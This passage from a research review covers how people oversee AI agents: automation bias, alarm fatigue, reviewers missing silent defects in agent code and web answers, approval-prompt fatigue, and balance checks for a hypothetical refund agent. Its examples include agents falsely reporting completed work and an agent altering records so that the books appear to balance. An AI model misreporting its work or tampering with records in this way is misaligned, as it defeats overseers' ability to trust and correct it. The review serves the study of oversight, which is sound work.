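The annotations, a simple form of explanation, did not protect against the AI's mistakes. Adding them to the percentage made no significant difference. Shown alone, they had a similar but weaker effect, helping when the AI was right and harming when it was wrong. This isn't surprising, because the annotations and the percentage come from the same algorithm, and an algorithm that misjudges a patient is also likely to highlight the wrong readings.

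An average would hide this damage when failures are rare. If the AI misled people in one case in a thousand and was at its best in the rest, average performance would still be 59.8% better than without AI, using the midpoints of the two ranges (60% better and 108% worse). That figure would mislead an overseer whose job is to catch the one bad case. Conditions in deployment might also be less favourable than in the experiment, because people who saw only ten cases each had little time to get used to an AI that was nearly always right.

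Most of the participants were students, and they rated historical cases instead of treating patients, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other jobs. But the result is a strong reason not to put the AI's confidence in a case at the top of the screen. The refund alert's "one in 56" is safer because it comes from a record of how earlier alerts turned out, not from the agent's assessment of its own work, and because it is far too low to reassure anyone who understands it.

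### Explanations and defects that nobody suspects

Some explanations are meant to reveal a flaw in the model itself, which could affect thousands of cases. One such flaw is reliance on a spurious cue, a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. For example, a model might learn to recognise a disease from a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations expose spurious cues. They planted artificial cues in the training data to produce models that verifiably relied on a cue, then applied three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution marks the parts of an input that most affected the output. Concept activation measures how strongly the model responds to a concept the user names, such as stripes. Training point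 ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a result.

All three were ineffective when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Concept activation requires the user to name a concept, so it can't test for one they haven't thought of. Feature attribution also sometimes indicated that a model depended on a cue it didn't use. An overseer relying on these explanations could therefore miss the real defect and spend time investigating one that doesn't exist.

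*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. It compares explanations from models that rely on a cue with explanations from models that don't. If the two sets differ, the explanations contain some information about the cue. But an overseer usually has no clean copy of the model to compare it with, and even a measurable difference might be too subtle for a person to notice.

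Both papers predate today's agents, so their scores don't indicate how well current interpretability tools find defects in large language models. But the design of Adebayo and colleagues' test is still useful. A tool for finding hidden defects should be tested on models with planted defects that the user doesn't know about, and on sound models to measure how often it raises false alarms. A demonstration in which the user already knows the answer is a much easier test.

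### Constraints for a system without physics

An ecological display can reveal a leak whatever its cause, because the missing water breaks a known law. The main obstacle to building such a display for AI is that no comparable law connects a customer's question to a language model's answer. But agents act through other systems that keep records, and some of those records must balance.

At the retailer, refunds should obey a balance much like the one for water:

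change in pending refunds = refunds confirmed − refunds paid

Suppose the agent confirms $28,000 of refunds in a day and the bank pays out $25,000. If nobody cancels a refund, the pending total should grow by $3,000. If it grows by only $2,880, then $120 of confirmed refunds is missing from the total. The overseer can see this gap without knowing whether the agent forgot to send the payment or sent it in a format the bank's software ignored. The gap is visible however confident the agent's message to the customer was.

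A similar balance might have exposed the false news digest that Wu describes, since the screen would have shown zero articles next to the finished digest.

Other constraints have to come from the people who deploy the agent. Permissions and budgets resemble the limits that engineers build into a plant, and stated requirements take the place of the plant's purposes. The table gives an example of each for the retailer, with one failure the example would expose and one it would miss.

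| Constraint | Example | Would expose | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may not delete orders | An attempted deletion | A permitted refund that never happened |
| Budget | At most 20 steps per conversation | An agent stuck in a loop | A false confirmation, which takes few steps |
| Balance | Confirmed refunds are either paid or pending | The missing $120 | $120 paid to someone who wasn't owed it |
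| Requirement | No customer receives another's address | The privacy leak, if a check can recognise it | Harm that no requirement covers |

Permissions and budgets are the easiest to display and are useful against an agent that goes badly off course, but many hidden failures stay well within them. Requirements can cover much more, but they are harder to check. A program can compare two addresses, but deciding whether a reply was "helpful and accurate" takes judgement. If a language model makes that judgement, the display again contains an AI's opinion, with the same risk of misleading the overseer as the nurses' percentages.

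Showing whether records balance looks the most promising for agents that handle money, stock or data. The evidence for this is indirect, such as the low rate of false success in Advani's telecom tasks. Comparing the number of records expected with the number received could also have exposed some of the silent errors in the research APIs.

These balances are weaker than the laws of physics in several ways. One is that an agent with write access can alter the records being checked, whereas water can't alter a flow meter. The agent might mark a refund as paid when it wasn't, and the books would balance even though the customer never got the money. The display should therefore use records that the agent can't change, such as the bank's.

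Ordinary business also breaks the rules when customers cancel, banks settle late or staff enter the wrong order number. If innocent discrepancies of $300 are common at the end of a day, nobody will investigate a gap of $120. Errors can also offset each other, since a refund paid twice would hide another of the same size that was never paid. Checking each order's balance separately partly solves both problems, but nobody can watch thousands of balances. A program would have to pick out the orders that don't add up, and the overseer would again have a queue of alerts to work through.

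For open-ended work, there may be very little that a constraint display can show. An agent writing a market analysis could stay within its spending limit and match every quotation to its source, yet still reach a foolish conclusion. The overseer then has to read the analysis itself, and the display can at most spare them the mechanical checks.

Vicente and Rasmussen hold that designers should use analysis to decide what a display contains, and experiments only to decide its form. This is reasonable for a tank of water, because engineers already know the equations that govern it. The retailer's designers would partly be guessing which constraints matter, so they need to test the content as well. Someone who has not seen the display should choose the seeded failures. Otherwise the test would include only failures the designers had already planned for, and the display would seem better at revealing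 unforeseen failures than it is.

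## Experiments on people reviewing the work of AI

When an agent writes a market analysis or plans a family outing, there is often no single figure, such as a balance, to check, so a person has to read the result and judge whether it is right. Few experiments have tested how well people do this. The two closest to this task are small and date from 2026, but their participants reviewed agents' answers, traces and code rather than gauges and X-ray images.

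### Checking a web agent's answers

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Its interface shows the agent's plan, each action with a short explanation, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Of the 31 attempts that ran to the end, 16 produced a wrong result. The hardest task was calculating how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the 12 attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. In another task, the log listed three items in a shopping cart that held only two, and the participant believed the log.

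Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, and some opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed wrong. That works for failures visible in the answer, but when a failure is hidden, they have no reason to open the trace.

The second study compared three ways of condensing the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A citation display gave a short justification of the answer, with links to annotated screenshots. A checklist showed which task requirements the agent had met and which assumptions it had made, for example that the family would bring no guests. Participants judged finished answers and could always open the full trace.

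When the answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart (9 of 23 judgements), 52% with the citations (12 of 23) and 65% with the checklist (15 of 23). Each display had its own tasks, so the checklist may have had easier errors. The checklist also took longer to use, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the other two. It did not make people suspicious of everything, since all 12 of their judgements of a correct answer were right.

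### Why a reasonable process misleads

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". These participants were comparing the agent's plan with what they would have done. This comparison exposes a bad plan, but it can miss a badly executed step in a good one. For example, a flowchart box labelled "look up youth ticket price" would look the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

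A reviewer can learn very little from seeing that a process looks reasonable. Suppose one run in ten fails, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of sound runs and 90% of failed ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing a reasonable process then lowers the chance of failure only from 10% to about 9.5%.

Supporting evidence can mislead people in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others opened only some of the screenshots but believed they had checked thoroughly. In the third study, people often checked the parts where right and wrong were clear, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

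Removing the process from the display didn't solve the problem, because participants then struggled to see how the pieces fitted together. They went back to the original trace eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

### A faster interface that caught no more errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on an item showed the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this interface and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

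| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after a miss (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which divides a difference by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People took less time to find errors with the new interface, a medium effect (−0.65), but their overall accuracy barely changed (0.18). The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the original trace. The largest effect was on people's confidence when they missed an error (0.85).

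All of these estimates are imprecise. The range for speed runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so it includes no effect, and the range for confidence starts just above zero. The study had 24 wrong answers per interface, but detecting even a large gain in the hit rate would take about 80. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Few people would do this in everyday use.

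Still, the rise in confidence should concern designers, because a reviewer who feels sure will approve work that they might otherwise have looked at again or asked a colleague about. The green ticks are a plausible cause. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a green tick.

### What a trace should show

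At the retailer, one requirement would be that the customer has received the $120 refund. A tick based on the agent's message would appear whether or not the bank had paid, so the interface should show a question mark until the payment record confirms the refund. This is a small change to the tested design, but no one has measured whether it would lower false confidence or raise the hit rate.

Participants valued the list of assumptions because it showed them where the agent could have chosen differently. For the retailer, one assumption might be "the customer means the most recent order". Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One participant preferred the checklist for this reason, and felt that the other two displays had conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". A trace should therefore show whether a search found no problem, found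 nothing or never took place.

Even a good checklist can't easily show whether the agent searched widely enough. A participant can confirm that a quoted price matches the website without learning that another website had a better source. Several participants said they would still need a search engine to check this, which means repeating part of the agent's work.

Participants still found the amount of text overwhelming, and many said the interface took time to learn. In a real product, software would have to write the requirements, assumptions and annotations, and it would make mistakes of its own. The study doesn't cover how reviewers would cope with those mistakes.

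People's preferences are a poor guide to which displays help them. In the second study, participants ranked the full trace last for overall preference, but those who also ranked the displays by usefulness for checking put it first. Every display came first for some participants and last for others. A team choosing a trace design should count the failures that people catch with each one.

It also has to define what counts as a failure. In the first study, one participant asked for all of a website's tuna appetisers, received five of the six, and decided that was probably good enough. This may be fine for recipes, but a reviewer who relaxes the standard after seeing the result could do the same when checking refunds. Writing down the requirements before the run makes it easier to see when the standard has changed.

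### Silent defects in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded what reviewers did at each stage of checking a coding agent's work. The 36 participants, who had at least basic Python skills, each received six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent delivered one correct solution, one with a visible defect that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a silent defect that the checks missed. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

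The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with silent defects.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the automatic ones | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The last row includes two defects that participants fixed by reading and editing the code without a targeted check. Participants fixed 26 of the 30 defects they recognised through targeted checks.

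In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. This was by far the most common reason they missed the defect. When they checked a risk specific to the task, they recognised the defect three times out of four. Helping reviewers work out what might be wrong would therefore do more good than telling them to check more. The exact counts depend on how the researchers classified each action, and two of them agreed on only 75% of a sample that both had coded.

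One of the tasks closely resembles the retailer's problem. The agent had to write a function that adds up a gym member's charges, subtracts refunds and ignores cancelled charges. The silent defect was that the function also ignored refunds.

Suppose a participant tests the defective function with an approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20. The function correctly ignores the cancelled charge and returns $50. The test is sensible and relevant, but it can't reveal the defect. If the participant instead enters a $50 charge and a $50 refund, the function still returns $50, although the total should be zero. To find the defect this way, the participant has to think of testing a refund, know that the total should be zero, and notice that the function returned a different number.

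In five of the 71 tasks, participants produced output that revealed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. Although the experiment didn't test this, writing down the expected result before running each test might help, because an output of $50 is much harder to overlook when the reviewer has written down zero.

Nine of the 12 people who had the refund defect fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable because the code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". The overall success rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers seeded. It also depends on who checks the code. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

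### Confidence after a miss

Participants rated their confidence in the final solution from 1 to 5. After missing a silent defect, they gave a 4 or a 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. An approval prompt with the question "How sure are you?" would therefore catch few of these misses.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, but only when compared with the same person's usual ratings. Of the sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves as more thorough on the task where they succeeded. A rating of "very thorough" is uninformative from a reviewer who always gives it, but a lower rating than usual may be a reason to have a second person review the work.

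Review time may also indicate whether a reviewer has missed a defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. But people who find a defect also need time to fix it, which partly explains the longer times, so making reviewers wait five more minutes might not have the same effect for the retailer. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably indicated whether a participant had missed the defect.

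### How quickly alertness fades

A visible failure might make people check the agent's next piece of work more carefully. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, compared with 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

If this result holds, it is a problem for the retailer, whose overseer sees about a thousand sound actions for each failure. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and three more successes would have raised the rate from 9% to 36%. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). Participants also did no better overall on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, and testing it requires a larger experiment that deliberately varies the gap.

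After the first round, participants saw which of their three solutions had worked. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in that round to 51% in the next. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of those checks were relevant, and they recognised more of the defects. One participant had been sure of all three solutions, learned that one had failed, and began looking for traps. Every participant got this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Even so, the result supports showing reviewers the seeded failures they missed, with the evidence that would have revealed them.

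Failures were far more common in both agent studies than they would be for a real overseer. Half of the answers in the web agent's final study were wrong, and a third of the coding tasks had silent defects. Since people miss more failures when failures are rare, the hit rates of 54% and 39% would probably be lower for similar failures that were as rare as the retailer's. The participants also knew that their job for the next hour was to check. But they had nothing at stake and were reviewing unfamiliar tasks, whereas someone who handles refunds every day may know better where to look.

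### Harsh grades with an AI label

A much larger experiment isolated the effect of knowing that a judgement came from AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with an incorrect grade of 5 out of 10. The grade came from a colleague for a random half of the teachers and from an AI system for the rest. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right and deserved an 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved a 2.

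Each teacher then gave their own grade, which should have been easy because a list showed which answers were correct. In the harsh version, teachers were still an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade when they believed a colleague had given the 5. With the AI label, the gap was 0.3 points (22%) larger after adjusting for differences between teachers. In the lenient version, the label made no reliable difference.

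General trust in machines doesn't easily explain this asymmetry. Teachers rated the AI as a less able grader than the colleague in both versions, but the difference was smaller when the grade was harsh. Goulas and colleagues suggest that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may partly have been justifying what they had already done.

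The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. These comparisons are less certain than the main result because the ranges for some groups overlap. Even so, they give a company little reason to choose its most enthusiastic AI users as overseers. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the team is developing training on overseeing AI. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, says there that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and they need to see how their own judgement is likely to fail.

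The effect is modest, at about a third of a point on a ten-point scale. Each teacher graded a single exercise, and no real student's future depended on it. Every suggested grade was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether removing the AI label would also lead people to change correct grades. For an oversight interface, the more important result may be that teachers stayed far from the fair grade under either label. The suggested grade influenced them even though the evidence against it was on the same page.

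People can also give an AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists underweighted AI predictions. The predictions did not improve their performance on average, but more information about the patient's context did. An interface that only made these radiologists more suspicious of the AI would not correct the underweighting.

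### Judging before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing functions are steps in an interface that make people think about a decision instead of accepting a suggestion. The simplest is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number or verdict one has already seen. They draw on experiments by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. Their work also suggests that people may dislike these interfaces.

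With this method, the teachers would have graded the exercise before seeing the 5. The retailer's overseer would read the customer's complaint and decide what refund, if any, the customer should get before seeing what the agent promised. If the overseer writes $40 and the agent has promised $120, the difference is obvious.

The method would not catch the refund that never happened, though. The overseer would write $120 and then see $120 in the agent's message, and the match would make the case look even safer. Judging first helps overseers catch bad decisions, but catching a false report requires checking what the agent did. For that, the overseer would first answer "Has the bank paid this customer?" using the payment record, with the agent's message hidden.

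If reviewers have to work out every answer themselves before seeing the agent's, the company saves little by using an agent. Reviewers who form their own view first may still defer to the AI, as some clinicians did when they abandoned correct diagnoses because of a computer's wrong advice. Requiring reviewers to form a view first makes the most sense for expensive or irreversible actions, and for a small random sample of the rest.

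### Partial explanations

A partial explanation gives some of the AI's reasoning and leaves the reviewer to complete it. De Jong and colleagues proposed partial explanations in 2025 as a form of cognitive forcing that reduces overreliance. The idea responds to the disappointing record of ordinary explanations. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes earlier studies in which explanations reduced overreliance, had no effect on it or increased it. It also cites a meta-analysis in which explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

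In the refund alert, a partial explanation could point to the order and the payment record but leave out the monitor's conclusion. The overseer would have to compare the two and say whether the money had arrived. This is quicker than starting from the customer's complaint, because the explanation already identifies the relevant records.

The weakness, as with the nurses' annotations, is that the AI still chooses what to show. If the agent looked up the wrong order, its partial explanation will point to that order too, and a reviewer who completes the reasoning correctly will reach a false conclusion. The reviewer might even be more confident in that conclusion because they worked it out themselves. The records should therefore be chosen by a fixed rule, such as "always show the customer's last five payments", rather than by the agent.

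### Warnings

Warning people about an AI's errors takes almost no effort. In the first of Vicente and Matute's three experiments, 175 students classified pictures of cells as showing a fictitious disease or not, depending on which of two colours was more common. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 pictures and was wrong on ten of them, always for the same mix of colours. One group learned beforehand that 20% of the suggestions were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third heard nothing about accuracy.

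Students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its wrong suggestions more often as the task went on. Those who had read about the 20% error rate stayed cautious and made fewer errors than the uninformed group in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. Their data support this only weakly, because the groups that read "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ reliably.

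Knowing how often the AI fails wasn't enough to stop people from following its bad advice. The uninformed students followed it, even though they later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups' estimates.

In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to keep repeating the AI's mistake once they worked without the AI. The third experiment added a group that never had AI suggestions. People who received both AI suggestions and the warning still made more errors than this group, so the warning offset only part of the harm from a biased AI.

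Accurately warning the retailer's overseer that one action in a thousand fails might well reassure them. They would soon stop noticing a vague warning shown on every screen. A more useful warning would identify what is missing in a particular case, such as "No payment record for this refund", but that is really an alert.

### Reasons before approval

In a position paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose that an interface should ask approvers to state their reasoning at high-stakes moments, to interrupt the habit of clicking "approve". They suggest asking "what assumption does this approval rest on?" and what evidence would change the approver's mind. They report no experiment on the proposal.

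The web agent studies give reason to doubt that requiring written explanations helps reviewers. In the second and third studies, participants had to explain each verdict in writing, and many wrote fluent explanations for wrong verdicts. They wrote them after deciding, so asking earlier might still help. But a reviewer who takes a reasonable process as proof of a correct answer could give that explanation before approving just as easily.

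The wording of the question could make a big difference. An overseer asked "Why are you approving this?" can answer by repeating the agent's account, but one asked "Which record shows that the customer was paid?" has to open the payment system. The specific question prompts a relevant check, whereas most of the reviewers in the coding experiment went wrong by making generic ones. However, the designer must already know what to ask about, and a fixed question about payments won't expose a leaked address. An open question leaves room for unfamiliar failures but is easier to answer without thinking.

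Writing reasons also takes too much time. If each takes 30 seconds, the retailer's 508 daily alerts would require more than four hours, over half of the overseer's shift, and all 10,000 actions would require 83 hours. People under that pressure would soon paste the same sentence into every box or have an AI write the reasons. The retailer's records would then be full of reasons nobody had thought about, but they might look better in an audit than a plain list of clicks.

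Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but don't think these remove the need for extra friction, because explanations can themselves anchor people and no display removes the fatigue of a long session. The web agent's final interface supports the point about anchoring, since it was easier to navigate but left people more confident when they missed errors.

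The retailer could test the proposal by dividing similar alerts at random among three approval prompts. Reviewers would have only the usual buttons in the first, give a reason in the second, and give the record that confirms the action in the third. Each prompt would need about 80 seeded failures, mixed with sound cases. The second prompt is worth including because typing anything slows people down, and the delay alone might account for some of the benefit.

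## Field studies and surveys of overseers at work

Most people in these experiments reviewed a handful of cases in a single session. Overseers at work see the same display for months, have other duties, and often never learn what they missed. This section starts with intensive-care nurses because researchers have counted their alarms in detail.

### Alarms in intensive care

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive-care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors raised about 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

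Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the alarms, covering six kinds of heart-rhythm problem, against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% to be false. The alarms' predictive value was therefore about 11%, still six times the retailer's 1.8%.

Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, 168 were true. Only 12 of those episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drugs, and all 12 were life-threatening. So roughly one in 300 of these alarms signalled an emergency that staff had to treat.

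Counts from other hospitals are similarly bad. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an average of 350 alerts per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital. It also describes an older study in which staff classified 2,176 alarms in a children's unit. About 68% were false, 26% came from staff handling the patient or equipment, and 5% led to a change in treatment. According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, intensive-care nurses spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms.

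In San Francisco, a few causes produced a large share of the alarms. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms that the nurse scientists checked. This patient's heartbeat gave a weak signal in six of the seven recording channels, so the software repeatedly raised alarms for a slow or stopped heart, although the seventh channel showed the beats clearly. Another patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute. The default alarm limit was 130 and nobody changed it, so the monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

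The hospital had also changed one alarm, for a fairly slow heart rhythm that needs no treatment, from the silent message the manufacturer intended to two beeps. It sounded 4,361 times in the month, and 95% of those alarms were false. Changing it back would have silenced about a third of the alarms that the nurse scientists checked, without hiding anything treatable. Drew and colleagues didn't try this, so we can't tell from their study whether nurses would then have responded better to the remaining alarms. The chemical-plant experiments suggest that they would, since people there acted on more alarms when more of them were real.

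The retailer could do something similar before it tightens the threshold for every alert. If one product or one badly set limit causes half of the false alerts, fixing it would remove them without losing hits elsewhere.

Some false alarms were hard to recognise because the bedside monitors displayed only two of the seven channels. In 8 of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that stops the circulation, only one channel was free of interference. The others showed interference that looked like fibrillation. A patient can cause this interference by brushing their teeth. The clear channel was often not displayed, so a nurse would have had to print all seven to see the normal heartbeat. An overseer has the same difficulty when a trace shows an AI agent's message but not the payment record.

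Nurses have an advantage over people who oversee agents, because they can walk over and look at the patient. The researchers checked only alarms, so their figures don't cover emergencies for which no alarm sounded.

### Approval prompts in everyday use

Coding agents similarly interrupt their users with a stream of approval prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them. By June 2026, half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. About 62% had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. The safer alternative is a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do little damage, but Anthropic describes this as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

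Users seem to supervise differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises a usage study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose from 5% to 9% of turns. This would fit a shift from approving each action to standing by and stepping in when something looks wrong. But people who disliked the product probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so part of the difference may come from who stayed. Users also interrupt when they change their minds, not only to catch failures.

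The right approval rate depends on how many requests deserve refusal, so the 97% doesn't prove that people click without looking. An overseer who judged the retailer's actions perfectly would approve 99.9% of them. OpenAI provides a real comparison from its coding agent, Codex, where an automated reviewer decides whether the agent may act outside its sandbox. In a sample of internal use from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of these requests, a rate that boredom can't explain because the reviewer is software.

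Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of permission requests. This shows that users read the plans. But some gap would exist even if users gave both kinds of request their full attention, because someone may reject a good plan if they prefer a different approach, while few people have preferences about a command that lists files.

Researchers can test whether people are paying attention by giving them requests they ought to refuse. In Anthropic's test, 86% of 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command. If they refused ordinary commands about as often as real users do (3%), their d′ was about 0.8, compared with 2.93 for the retailer's monitor. This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate alone, although the testers had no project of their own to protect.

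Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, while those who saw it after 50 or more prompts stopped it about 5% of the time. The drop suggests approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic gives no figures for how often testers refused safe commands, so we can't tell whether they became worse at recognising danger or just more willing to approve.

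Before Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, it compared sessions from May and June in which users approved actions themselves with sessions in auto mode. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. However, the comparison covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and a language model graded the harm.

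Suppose, using invented totals, that the company flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto-mode sessions. The percentages above would then mean 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with auto mode, so auto mode would look safer even though it had slightly more harmful sessions. The comparison therefore needs the share of all sessions that were harmful. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

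The same problem affects the finding that auto-mode users on team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), since these users may have been more productive anyway. The main evidence for replacing routine prompts is therefore the controlled test, in which the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

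### How developers check an agent's work

Usage data can't explain why overseers click what they do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom used coding agents every day. The developers oversaw their agents in four ways: they set limits before the agent started (for example, by listing things it must never delete), worked out a plan with it, occasionally watched it run, and reviewed the result.

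Developers rarely monitored the agent live, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. The researchers suspect this is because developers split the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. Developers usually noticed trouble when a run took unusually long. Correcting the agent halfway through often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Anthropic now promotes leaving agents to run for hours, and restarting a run that long loses much more work. Developers with longer runs may have had to change their habits since these interviews.

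The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's finished code, which they found harder than reviewing their own. When they asked the agent to fix a problem, they often had to read everything again in case it had changed something else, so they took shortcuts.

Some developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. One said of the steps between plan and result, "I don't care what it does in between." The people who reviewed the web agent's answers made much the same assumption when they accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. Several developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and one thought that good enough tests would remove the need to look at the code at all. It is doubtful that tests are usually that good, given how many flawed patches passed theirs in the security study by Bai and colleagues.

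The developers also skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd, and they relied on the agent most for the work they knew least about. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the work is correct, but it is weaker than it seems if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

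Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. This seems fair, because nobody can read everything an agent produces and still save time by using it. The developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One who worked on part of a larger system approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on demos.

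But the interviews can't measure how many failures each shortcut lets through. A developer whose tests missed a defect that nobody has found yet would sincerely report that relying on tests works well. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked for the same company as the researchers and had generous budgets and early access to new tools, so other developers may check less or check differently.

### A right answer by the wrong method

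Passi and Singh observed what happened when experts did check the work behind a result. They did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks, and the research institute Data & Society published it as *The Oversight Fallacy* in July 2026.

In one task, the agent had to analyse how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The correct method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies. The agent delivered a tidy file, and its figures were close enough to the right answer to pass the laboratory's check. When the team reviewed how the agent had produced them, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but an unusually slow one would have given a wrong answer.

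Comparing the agent's result with the right answer doesn't reveal this failure. For the retailer's refunds, checking the outcome against the bank's record is enough, because the customer cares only about being paid. Checking the outcome isn't enough when people will reuse the agent's method on new data, or when the result counts as evidence only if the method was sound.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checked the data by plotting the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines rise and fall together, something has gone wrong at an earlier stage. Like the funnel in the reservoir display, the plot relies on a rule that valid data must follow, and it takes a second to read.

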